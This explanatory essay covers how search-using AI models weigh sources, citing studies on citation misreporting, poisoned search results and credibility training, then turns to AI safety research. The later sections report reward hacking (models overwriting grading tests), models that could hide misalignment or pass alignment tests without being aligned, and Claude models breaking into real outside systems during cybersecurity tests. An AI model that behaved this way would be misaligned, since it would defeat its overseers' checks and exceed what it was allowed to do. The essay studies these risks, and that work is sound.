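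A model can cite an excellent source for a claim that the source doesn't make. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models with search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and downloaded the pages that the models cited. In 30.6% of the 761,495 citations they could evaluate, the sentence citing the page misreported it, usually by stating something that the page didn't contain. In 27.1%, the type of source was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited in answer to a medical question.

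Models that were better at choosing sources tended to be worse at reporting them accurately. GPT-5 again chose respectable sources, with only 8.0% unsuitable, but it misreported 42.3% of them. Claude Haiku misreported 12.3%, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. A GPT-5 claim that cites a government agency is therefore less reliable than the citation suggests.

A correct answer can also come with useless citations. All ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs and misreported them 80–100% of the time.

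Seo and colleagues call their failure rates lower bounds, because they often couldn't download forum pages, which are more likely to be unsuitable. The misreporting rate seems less certain to be a lower bound, because an accurate sentence would look invented if it was based on a table or chart that text extraction had lost. A language model made all the judgements, though it agreed well with human annotators on samples of 200.

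Models from the same company had similar results, and differences between companies accounted for 88–96% of the variation. Seo and colleagues suspect that the companies' search systems cause these differences. But companies also train their models differently, and the comparison can't separate the effect of search from that of training. Jin and colleagues varied the model and the search tool separately. A DeepSeek model without step-by-step reasoning scored 70 with one search tool and 76 with a better one. The reasoning version scored 76 with the worse tool and 74 with the better one, so the better tool and the reasoning model each helped, but using both was no better than using either alone.

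Searching the web seems to make answers to everyday questions only slightly more accurate. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots on subjects where bad information can do harm. They compared three models with and without search on the 1,162 questions that called for facts.

| Model | Factual accuracy without search | With search | Highly credible sources |
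|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 | 63.2% |

Only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant, although its sources were the least credible of the three. The credibility ratings come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates publishers, so they don't show whether a particular page was right. Many of the questions were about settled matters, such as which foods are high in protein, and searching the web may do little to improve a model's answers to those. The accuracy score came from software that broke each answer into claims, searched Google for evidence, and used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether the claims were correct. The software might well have marked a false claim correct if twenty sites had copied it.

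### An eye condition that didn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a condition called bixonimania to see what language models would do with it. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024 her team put out two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted without peer review.

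According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the invented disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" by April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it.

Anyone who had read the preprints would have known they were fake, since at least one stated that it was entirely made up. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström lists other clues. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the university doesn't exist, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Slocum and colleagues' models also absorbed false claims from documents that began with a warning, though during training.

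The chatbots showed some caution. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

She designed the project to show how web text gets into training data. But the first answers appeared so soon after the posts that Copilot and Gemini probably found the material by searching. ChatGPT was still liable to suggest the condition in 2025, and by then the material could also have been in its training data.

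Some researchers were no more careful than the chatbots. A peer-reviewed article described bixonimania as an emerging condition and cited one of the preprints. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the condition look more real to the models. It might well have looked more real to human readers too, who would expect a medical journal to have checked. The journal retracted the article in March 2026.

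Several chatbots began giving correct answers after *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026. By then a search for the name led to an account of the hoax, so a correct answer no longer required much checking. The two magazines' examples show that widely used products made the error, but not how often they made it.

### Compared with lateral reading

A professional fact-checker would have caught bixonimania within a minute or two by searching for the university. The agents can be judged by the same habits, though none of these studies was designed to test for lateral reading.

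**Leaving the page.** Fact-checkers left an unfamiliar page within seconds. GPT-4o clearly failed to do this when it searched only once about the fine. But GPT-5 made five or more tool calls on 62% of the questions with a false article, and o3 did so on 42%, so these agents often went beyond the first page. Agents can also be far more persistent than a person. GPT-5 once made 162 calls to put a series of regulations in order and still got the order wrong.

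**Investigating the source.** Shah and Ozgur report how many calls the agents made but don't sort them by purpose, so Chen and colleagues' figures are a better indication of how often agents investigated a source. Their software answered searches close to the original question from prepared results and sent other searches to live Google. A search for who was behind an unfamiliar brand would probably have gone to Google. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 0.12 live searches per case, GPT-5.4-mini made 0.04, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 1.57.

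Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every planted product but hardly investigated any source, so it must have picked up on warning signs in the search results themselves. This worked well against several planted pages pushing the same product. It may work less well against a single honest-looking company post, whose only warning sign is that nobody else has confirmed it.

**Choosing what to open.** Fact-checkers read the search results before clicking and skipped sites with a stake in the matter. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5's sources overlapped least with the first five pages of Google's results, while 55% of the sources from Tavily, the lowest-ranked tool, appeared there. GPT-5 evidently doesn't just take the top results, though the overlap can't show how it chooses. Agents still often cite interested parties. In Seo and colleagues' data, 21% of citations were to companies and 29% to blogs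 and social media, compared with 17.5% to official institutions and 9% to research.

Fact-checkers followed citations to the original reporting, but agents seem prone to count a citation as support without following it. Across the 13 models Chen and colleagues tested, planted pages that referred to one another produced an endorsement in 37% of cases, compared with 14% for a single official-looking page. Following those references would have shown that they all led back to one unsupported page.

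The agents in the invented webs differed most from people in how they weighed what they found. In some runs on the question about the fine, GPT-5 opened five or six articles, including some with the correct figure, and still answered $8.7 million. On another question, o1 made ten calls and reported that the data were incomplete, although several articles contained the answer. Better searching would not have helped in either case, because the agents already had access to what they needed. An agent with the same weakness could find the laboratory's report on the monitor, read the 70% figure in it, and still tell the buyer that the figure is 99%.

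## Can models be taught to check a claim before repeating it?

An agent that repeats a false figure may have stopped searching too soon, or it may have read the right figure and discounted it. Developers can try to correct either fault by giving the model instructions, training it further, or changing how software picks the pages it reads. Instructions are the easiest to try because anyone can write them.

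### Telling a model to check

Mike Caulfield has worked for more than a decade on using search to check claims. His method, SIFT, which is close to lateral reading, has four steps: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace the claim to its origin. He turned it into prompts for chatbots, which he released in *SIFT Toolbox for Claude Released* and *Deep Background GPT Released*. The Deep Background prompt is thousands of words long and, as Caulfield admits in *SIFT for AI*, uses up a free account's reasoning allowance in about two minutes. A guide from AACE, an association for computing in education, describes the routine. The user enters a claim of one or two sentences, types "another round" to make the model review its own check, and then asks for a table of sources and a summary.

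Caulfield also suggests a much shorter follow-up that asks for the evidence for and against a claim. In an example that Willison (2025) discusses, a model first found compelling evidence on both sides of whether a photograph was real, then firmly concluded that it was fake. So a second pass can change an answer, but one example can't show how often the change is an improvement.

Simple instructions have helped little or not at all where researchers have measured their effect. *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model rate the trustworthiness of its documents before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA. The model's score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, a gain of about one answer in 600. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) gave a search agent a defensive prompt and then planted eight reworded copies of a false claim in its search results. With the prompt, the copies overturned 61.0% of the answers the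 agent had previously got right, compared with 58.8% without it.

A warning doesn't give the agent information from pages it never opened. Caulfield's prompts may work better because they tell the model to search. Comparing them with a plain request to check the claim would show how much the procedure adds. *FALCA* (2026) builds a similar idea into a search agent's standing instructions. The agent must list any assumptions it has added to the question and search for evidence against them, and it may not base a final claim on search result snippets.

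A model can also help a person check a claim without giving a verdict. *ReadProbe* (2023) was an early tool of this kind. In 2025, TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, set two such tasks under the name DRAGUN. As *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) explains, a system reads a news article and writes questions that a careful reader should ask, for example about the publisher's bias or motives. It then writes a report, with citations, to help the reader judge the article. The organisers score the results against rubrics and don't ask for a label of true or false, according to *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026). The reader still depends on the citations being accurate, and in Seo and colleagues' tests of chatbots with search, nearly a third of citations were inaccurate.

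### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their origin. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company's rules take priority over developers' instructions, which take priority over users' instructions. The first version of the Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, ranked tools last. It told models to assume that tool output, such as web search results, contains untrusted data, and to treat any instructions in it as information rather than as commands.

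Under that rule, the monitor company can't make a model recommend its product by hiding a command in its blog post. But the 99% figure is information rather than a command, and the rule doesn't help a model decide whether to believe it. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that false evidence is currently a bigger danger than hidden commands.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies more on judgement. It compares Claude to experienced professionals, whom people trust to work without rigid checklists. This seems sensible for source checking, since no checklist could cover every kind of page. But it makes compliance harder to measure, because an outsider can more easily tell whether an agent looked for an independent test than whether it weighed the result well. Anthropic also acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

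### Training on rated documents

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models a credibility rating of high, medium or low with each document. Putting the ratings in the prompt had mixed effects, so they fine-tuned models to use the ratings. They collected about 15,000 examples, each with a question and rated documents. They gave GPT-3.5 the right answers and had it write explanations that referred to the ratings, then trained the models to produce similar explanations.

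One test used 480 four-option questions and mixed real news with articles that language models had written to support wrong answers. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored 20.4% without credibility ratings, 31.5% with ratings in the prompt, and 61.3% after the training. Ratings in the prompt lowered the score of a 70-billion-parameter model without this training from 43.0% to 27.9%.

The gain is large, but the researchers knew which articles were fake and had rated them accordingly. The experiment shows that a model can learn to follow correct ratings, but not where those ratings would come from. In the training data, the ratings reflected only how well a document matched the question, which is a poor guide to whether it is true. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 papers on producing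 such ratings automatically. The usual method is to detect signals such as bias or persuasion techniques and combine them into a score. These signals come from the text itself, so a plainly worded post with an invented figure may well be rated credible.

Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, tested what happens when a source's rating is wrong. They gave fact-checking models a claim and several pieces of evidence, each labelled with its source's reliability, then swapped the "high" and "low" labels without changing any of the texts. In their view, the evidence should decide the verdict, while the labels should affect only the model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence.

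Confidence moved as the researchers wanted in 49 of 50 comparisons, and so did requests for more evidence. But changing the labels also changed 4–23% of confident verdicts in the Qwen3 models. When the researchers stated their rule in the prompt, that share rose from 8.9% to 20.0% in one model. Almost all of those changes were to or from "not enough information". The prompt had also advised the model to ask for more evidence when only weak sources were available, so the model was partly following instructions.

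The proposed rule seems too strict for a claim like the monitor's. The only evidence in the company's post is the company's own word, so a model that learns the company is unreliable has good reason to change its verdict from "supported" to "not enough information", but not to "refuted". Reversals between "supported" and "refuted" made up 13–40% of the changed verdicts in the main test.

To remedy this, Su and colleagues trained models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded them for giving the same verdict both times. This reduced the share of verdicts that changed from 8.9% to 7.8% in a model with 4 billion parameters, but it did not reduce reversals. It had no detectable effect in a model with 8 billion parameters.

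### Estimating reliability before retrieval

Software can also take reliability into account when it chooses the pages. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, did this by extending a method for combining crowdsourced labels. Like the Google team's rating of websites, it estimates the right answers and the sources' reliability in turn. A model answers a set of test questions from each source separately, and the software takes a weighted vote on each question. A source's reliability *w* is the share of its answers that agree with the winning answers. Its weight in the next round is

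*v* = *N* *w* − 1

where *N* is the number of sources, which is also the largest possible number of different answers. A source that is right one time in *N*, about what guessing would achieve, therefore gets no weight.

In one example, the question was when a television series would return. Two of the six sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three gave no answer. The two that agreed had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which gave them weights of 0.56 and 0.92. The source that gave November 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so its answer won, and it was correct.

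To answer a new question, the system works down the list from the most reliable source and stops when it has four that address the question. With a thousand simulated sources, GPT-4o-mini answered 76.8% of questions correctly, against 78.0% when it consulted all of them, which cost about a hundred times as much. Accuracy fell to 68.9% when the system took the four most reliable sources whether or not they addressed the question.

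Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with true shares of correct statements of 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. The method judged about 94% of the politicians' individual claims correctly but only 80% of the account's, because less had been written about recent events. The researchers expect more trouble with specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare, and the monitor is such a topic. The weighted vote also has no test for copying, so twenty copyists with decent records on other subjects would outvote the laboratory.

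### Rewarding an agent for reaching the evidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned rewards. Most researchers who train search agents this way reward only a correct final answer. As recently as October 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* listed training on deliberately poisoned search results as a promising direction for future work.

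Yang and colleagues have since done this. They used Wikipedia questions that take several steps to answer and, for each question, altered the collection of pages in five ways:

1. Add reworded copies of the passage that contains the answer.
2. Add up to eight short pages that state a false answer.
3. Add the same short pages with the true answer in place of the false one.
4. Rewrite the original passage so that the answer changes.
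5. Delete the original passage, so that the agent should decline to answer.

The true and false pages have the same wording, so an agent has to find the original passage to succeed. It can't rely on distrusting a certain style or rejecting repeated claims.

A larger model, given a hint about which articles to look for, first produced worked examples of such searches. The researchers removed the hint and fine-tuned a smaller model on the successful searches, then trained it with reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 1 point if the agent had retrieved the original passage and 0.25 if it had not. Declining to answer earned 1 point if the passage was missing and nothing if it was there, and a wrong answer lost λ points. The agent also earned a bonus for reaching the evidence.

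The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters when eight false pages were present. The first column counts only questions that the agent had answered correctly without them.

| Method | Switched to the false answer | Reached the original passage | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Defensive prompt | 61.0% | 7.9% | 4.7% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 63.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
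| Filtering clusters of similar pages | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| EchoSpec with the cluster filter | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% |

The cluster filter alone did slightly better than EchoSpec on the first measure, but it depends on there being a cluster to detect. With a single false page, 35.4% of answers switched under the filter, compared with 14.3% under EchoSpec.

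In a separate analysis of three agents, the agents gave the false answer in 70–85% of cases when they had not retrieved the original passage, and in 25–34% when they had. Most of the harm therefore came from stopping too early, but the agents still made errors with the evidence in front of them, as GPT-5 did in the invented webs.

EchoSpec roughly triples the share of correct answers, but only to about one in six. The models were small and the questions were hard. To build the training data, the researchers had to know the right answer to each question and which passage contained it, information that nobody has for most new technical claims.

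Another reward could focus on how an agent uses what it finds. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed a check for correctness. In a third of them, the cited pages traced back to too few independent sources. The researchers devised a scale from 1 to 7 based on whether an answer, in order, cites a relevant page, cites several, cites independent ones, points out disagreement, and handles it well. They trained a small model to score answers on this scale and used its scores as the only reward for another model, which wrote answers from fixed sets of pages.

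On 512 questions, a separate judge's average mark rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Much of this came from basic improvements, with answers lacking a valid citation falling from 186 to 20. Answers that failed on independence rose from 123 to 172, presumably because more answers reached that check. The share with full marks rose from 4.9% to 9.8%. When every available page copies one source, an honest answer can score no more than 3, so a model might get a higher reward by presenting the copies as independent.

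Rewards can also teach a model to take shortcuts. *Veri-R1* (2025) rewarded a fact-checking model for selecting the right evidence. Without an additional weight for valid reasoning, the model found a shortcut, and the share of its answers that included all the necessary evidence dropped sharply after 60 training steps. Even the finished model changed 16–50% of its confident verdicts when Su and colleagues changed only the source labels, though they didn't test it in its own search system.

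### Favouring a source over the facts

A model that repeatedly sees one source do well may stop looking at what that source offers. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied this in 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared pairs of items in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted the cases where the model chose exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the model typically chose the worse item 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the sites were swapped.

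They then produced such a preference by training three models to choose the better of two products from invented shops. If one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time when the products were equally good. If it had the better product in half the pairs, they showed no preference. Balanced training also removed most of an existing preference for Amazon, lowering it from 54–63% to 50–52%.

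If independent laboratories are right more often than vendors, a model should learn this and use it when it knows nothing else, so training it to treat all sources of technical claims equally would be a mistake. But the source should not outweigh direct evidence about the item. One of the more useful remedies was to supply a missing fact. When the researchers listed the same price for both products, the preference for one shop fell in all five models they tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that the website had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference. Telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap worked better, but it only counters one prejudice by adding another.

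### Counting both kinds of error

Training a model to distrust misleading pages can also make it distrust accurate ones. *SOAR* (2026) replaced the correct evidence with misleading text in 5% of the training examples. After this training, one standard search agent fabricated 18.2% of its answers, up from 16.1%, apparently because it had learned to rely less on what it found. SOAR's own training method limited the rise to 0.3 percentage points. EchoSpec's false pages probably did less of this harm because the true passage usually remained available and the model was rewarded for finding it.

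A test that contains only false claims can't detect excessive doubt. Suppose three models each judge 100 true claims and 100 false ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| Model | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Correct judgements out of 200 | Likelihood ratio of "accept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 60 | 5 | 135 | 95/60 = 1.6 |
| Sceptical about everything | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10/10 = 1.0 |
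| Checks the evidence | 15 | 15 | 170 | 85/15 = 5.7 |

The credulous model is more useful than the sceptical one, even though it accepts most of the false claims. The sceptical model accepts true and false claims equally often, so users can't use its answers to tell which claims are true. It looks best if only the false claims are counted.

Rates of declining to answer also need to be compared across conditions, because declining is right only when the evidence is missing. Yang and colleagues tested a defence in which several copies of a model debate the retrieved pages. With a single false page present, the model switched to the false answer only 7.4% of the time, the lowest rate of any method. But it declined to answer 84% of questions when the evidence was missing and 76% when nothing was wrong. EchoSpec declined 38% and 28%, so it distinguished the two cases better, but still not well.

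How much doubt is right depends on the cost of a mistake, and EchoSpec's penalty λ makes this explicit. Suppose the agent has found the original passage and its answer is correct with probability *p*. Answering then earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, and declining earns nothing, so answering pays when

*p* > λ/(1 + λ)

Ordinary training sets λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0, which makes any guess worthwhile. When evidence was missing in one experiment, this training cut the rate of declining to answer from 47% to between 3% and 14%. Yang and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so an answer with a 10% chance of being right is still worth giving. A firm deciding whether to dismiss its human checkers would want a much higher threshold. Setting λ to 4 would make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

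### Checking the monitor claim

A buyer asks an agent whether the monitor really catches 99% of deceptive outputs. With the probabilities from the earlier examples, a full check could go like this:

1. **Find the original.** The agent searches for the figure together with the product's name and compares dates and wording. All 21 pages lead back to the company's post. The agent reads the post itself, because a copy may have dropped a condition.
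2. **Look for data.** The post doesn't identify the test outputs, the people who labelled them, or the number of honest outputs flagged by mistake. The agent looks for a technical report and finds none.
3. **Identify interests.** The company profits from a high figure, which is why a company with a weak monitor might well publish the same post. The likelihood ratio of 1.5 already allows for this, so the agent shouldn't subtract for it again. The buyer's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.27.
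4. **Discount the copies.** None of the twenty sites tested anything or chose its material by the company's record. The probability stays at 0.27.
5. **Seek an independent test.** The agent searches for the product's name with words such as "evaluation" and "missed", and finds the laboratory's report of 70%. It checks that the laboratory has no ties to the company and did not borrow its test set. A failure to confirm has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.95, or 0.21, and the probability falls to 0.07.
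6. **State the remaining doubt.** One laboratory has tested the monitor once. If it used 200 deceptive outputs, chance alone leaves a range of about 64% to 76%. That can't explain the gap to 99%, but a newer version of the monitor or an easier set of outputs could.

A good answer would tell the buyer that the company reports a detection rate of 99% without published data, that one independent laboratory measured 70%, and that the two may have tested different material. It would also explain that, out of 1,000 deceptive outputs, the monitor would miss about 10 at the company's rate and 300 at the laboratory's, so the buyer's firm should keep its human checkers for now.

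If the agent had found no independent test, the probability would have stayed at 0.27. The agent should then call the figure unconfirmed rather than false, particularly if the product is new and nobody has had time to test it. The buyer could ask the company for its test data, or try the monitor on a few hundred known cases of deception.

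## How does web text shape what models believe about AI safety?

A monitor that flags deceptive outputs is a safety product, so an agent that advises the buyer to keep human checkers is also taking a position on AI safety. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to act as its developers intend and within ethical limits. Models learn about AI safety from web text, as they do about everything else, but some of that text is about the models themselves.

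Web text can change what a model believes about AI risks and safety methods, such as whether monitors catch most deception. It can also change the model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives people. Either can change without the other. A model might believe that AI systems often deceive people and still be honest, or think deception is rare but deceive someone when a task rewards it. An experiment that measures only conduct is therefore weak evidence about belief, and vice versa.

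### Can warnings about AI make models behave worse?

The web contains many stories, forum posts and research papers in which AI systems lie, seek power or resist being shut down. In 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that training on such text might make models behave the same way, a problem he called self-fulfilling misalignment. A model learns from the text what AI systems tend to do, and when its developer asks it to act as an AI assistant, it fills in the role from what it has read. Turner's suggested remedies include removing such text, adding more text about well-behaved AI, and marking the worrying text so that the model keeps it apart from its own role. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner describes the danger as still "pretty hypothetical".

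Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of longer and better material. For one model, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, about 9.3% of the web text. For two others, they added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI chose badly in one model's set and well in the other's, and each document explained why the AI had avoided the alternative.

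The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The added documents covered only the situations in the article-based questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question.

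| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because they raised misaligned choices by six points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. Guessing would give 50%, so a model at 45% or 51% may have no settled tendency.

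Removing text about AI helped more than one would expect from that small effect. But the filter removed ordinary news about AI as well as warnings and science fiction, so it is unclear which kind of text was responsible. The researchers trained each model only once, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

They then gave all four models the same further training, with about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained with good examples still chose the misaligned action less often than the model pretrained on ordinary web text, 9% of the time compared with 34%. The harm from bad examples disappeared, and the model pretrained with them ended up slightly better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can more easily correct bad behaviour that a model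 has already learned to represent. However, some of the harm persisted when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining.

Good examples also worked when they were added late in training. When the researchers added 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of training, the finished model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they spread ten times as many tokens throughout. The added examples also lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

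These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the honest option there may not act honestly in a long task. The later training also left out reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily.

In early 2025 Anthropic ran related experiments on its own models to study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by violating the intent of a request. The researchers wrote one set of documents describing a Claude that often does this and another describing a Claude that never does. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. Training on the documents that described frequent reward hacking made models reward hack more. Later training removed the most serious cases, such as overwriting the tests that graded a program, but some models still reasoned slightly more about maximising their reward.

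More recently, Anthropic trained Claude models on documents consistent with its constitution. This reduced misaligned conduct in honeypot tests, which tempt a model to misbehave, even when the tests differed from the training tasks. Training on good answers to difficult questions and reinforcement learning in varied settings also helped. Most of the experiments used models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test scenario, so their pretraining data couldn't have included it. This precaution will be harder to take with newer models, because published safety tests become part of the web text available for training.

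### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

Critics of Turner's argument reply that one more essay makes almost no difference. Models are trained on trillions of tokens, including thousands of stories about good and bad AI and millions about good and bad people. Tice and colleagues' experiment supports this reply, since its bad examples came to about 5 billion tokens, or roughly 750,000 essays of 5,000 words, and had only a modest effect. But this doesn't show that the combined effect of everything people write about AI is small, because the total is far larger than one author's share.

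Another reply is that warnings help people prepare, which outweighs any small effect on models. If the effect were large, developers could remove the text from their training data without anyone having to stop publishing. This seems right, and the experiment suggests an easier remedy, since adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Some people in the field also fear that others will use Turner's argument to blame AI's problems on those who warn about them, but these experiments wouldn't justify that.

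### Beliefs about AI are a separate matter

The same remedy could make a model's beliefs less accurate. Suppose a developer adds millions of documents in which AI systems consider deceiving their users and always decide against it. The model may behave better as a result, but it may also conclude that AI systems seldom deceive anyone. If so, it would give bad advice to a buyer who asked whether a monitor was necessary. Tice and colleagues didn't measure such beliefs, so this is only a possibility. Removing the text about AI has a different drawback, because a model trained on little text about deceptive AI can't help much with catching it.

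Beliefs about AI safety seem easy to plant. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents to plant false claims in models, and the models mostly came to believe the plausible ones. "Catastrophic risk from this company's models is low" is plausible whether or not it is true, so it would probably be easy to plant.

A planted belief might also affect related ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* asks, for example, whether a model that has learned of a new planet also expects astronomers to update their textbooks. For AI safety, one could check whether a model taught that monitors are reliable also expects companies to need fewer human reviewers.

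One way to find out what current models think of AI risk is to ask them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of its own models, includes Claude's review of the misalignment section. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Claude raised the concern that training might have taught the models to do well on the company's alignment tests without making them aligned. Claude can evidently criticise its developer's argument when asked, but this is weak evidence of what it believes, since it is a single answer, given after reading the report, and Anthropic decided to publish it.

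A better survey would ask several models about specific risks and, as with the monitor claim, compare their answers with their practical advice, such as how much a firm should spend on monitoring. A developer can train a model to give balanced answers to questions about AI risk, but its practical advice might still reflect a different view.

### Why credibility is hard to judge here

Much of the research on AI safety appears in preprints, forum posts and companies' own reports, and often only the companies have the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls the science of losing control of AI nascent at best. She argues that it has no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims that outsiders could cleanly verify. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell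 whether training has made it safer or only taught it to pass the test.

Track records, which Goldman considered a novice's best guide, are little use for judging claims about rare disasters. Suppose a company puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a critic puts it at 5%. A year without a catastrophe has probability 0.999 on the company's estimate and 0.95 on the critic's. The likelihood ratio is about 1.05, so such a year is only very weak evidence for the company's estimate over the critic's.

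Source preferences can lead a model to trust a claim too much or too little. Models tend to trust institutions more than individuals, and by that standard Turner's essay deserved little weight. Yet Tice and colleagues credit it and essays by three other writers with inspiring their experiment, and say their paper would not exist without them. Readers could examine the essay's argument, and anyone with enough computing power could test it, so the author's standing added little.

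A long report from a well-known company would also do well under this preference, even though the company has an interest in the conclusion. But a model shouldn't discount everything in such a report. A company is much less likely to invent a failing than to exaggerate a success, so its admissions deserve more belief than its reassurances. Anthropic's risk report contains both. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers. A model that gives the whole report one credibility score would treat that disclosure and the company's favourable conclusions as equally credible.

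### A real claim: the risk was low

In the August report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models as low. The rating covers the models it had on 15 July 2026, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It does not cover later models, such as Claude Mythos 5.1.

The "low" rating is an increase from the previous report, which rated the same risk "very low". Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's individual claims together would imply "very low" again, and that the company chose the higher rating because it was less certain of them. "Low" also has no number attached, so readers can't score its accuracy later as they could with the monitor's 99%.

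The argument has eight main claims. The most important is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably couldn't undermine the company's oversight without leaving signs. Several other claims depend on this one, because they treat the lack of any sign of severe misalignment as evidence that the models aren't severely misaligned.

How good that evidence is depends on the probability *d* that Anthropic would notice severe misalignment if it existed. If an aligned model never gives a false alarm, the likelihood ratio in favour of there being no severe misalignment is

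1 / (1 − *d*)

which is 10 if *d* is 0.9, 2 if *d* is 0.5, and 1 if *d* is 0. A model that was good at hiding would push *d* towards 0, and the clean record would then mean nothing. Anthropic lists among its own limitations that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and might recognise tests more often than it believes.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents but missed a fourth from January, which came to light in August. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should trust Anthropic to notice misalignment when it overlooked these incidents until it went back to look for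 them.

Anthropic then searched far more widely, scanning 481 million transcripts and having Claude review 9.2 million of them. It found the same four incidents but no others as serious. This is fairly good evidence that there were few other break-ins of this kind, but weaker evidence about misconduct that a model takes care to hide. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they recklessly pursued their tasks despite evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

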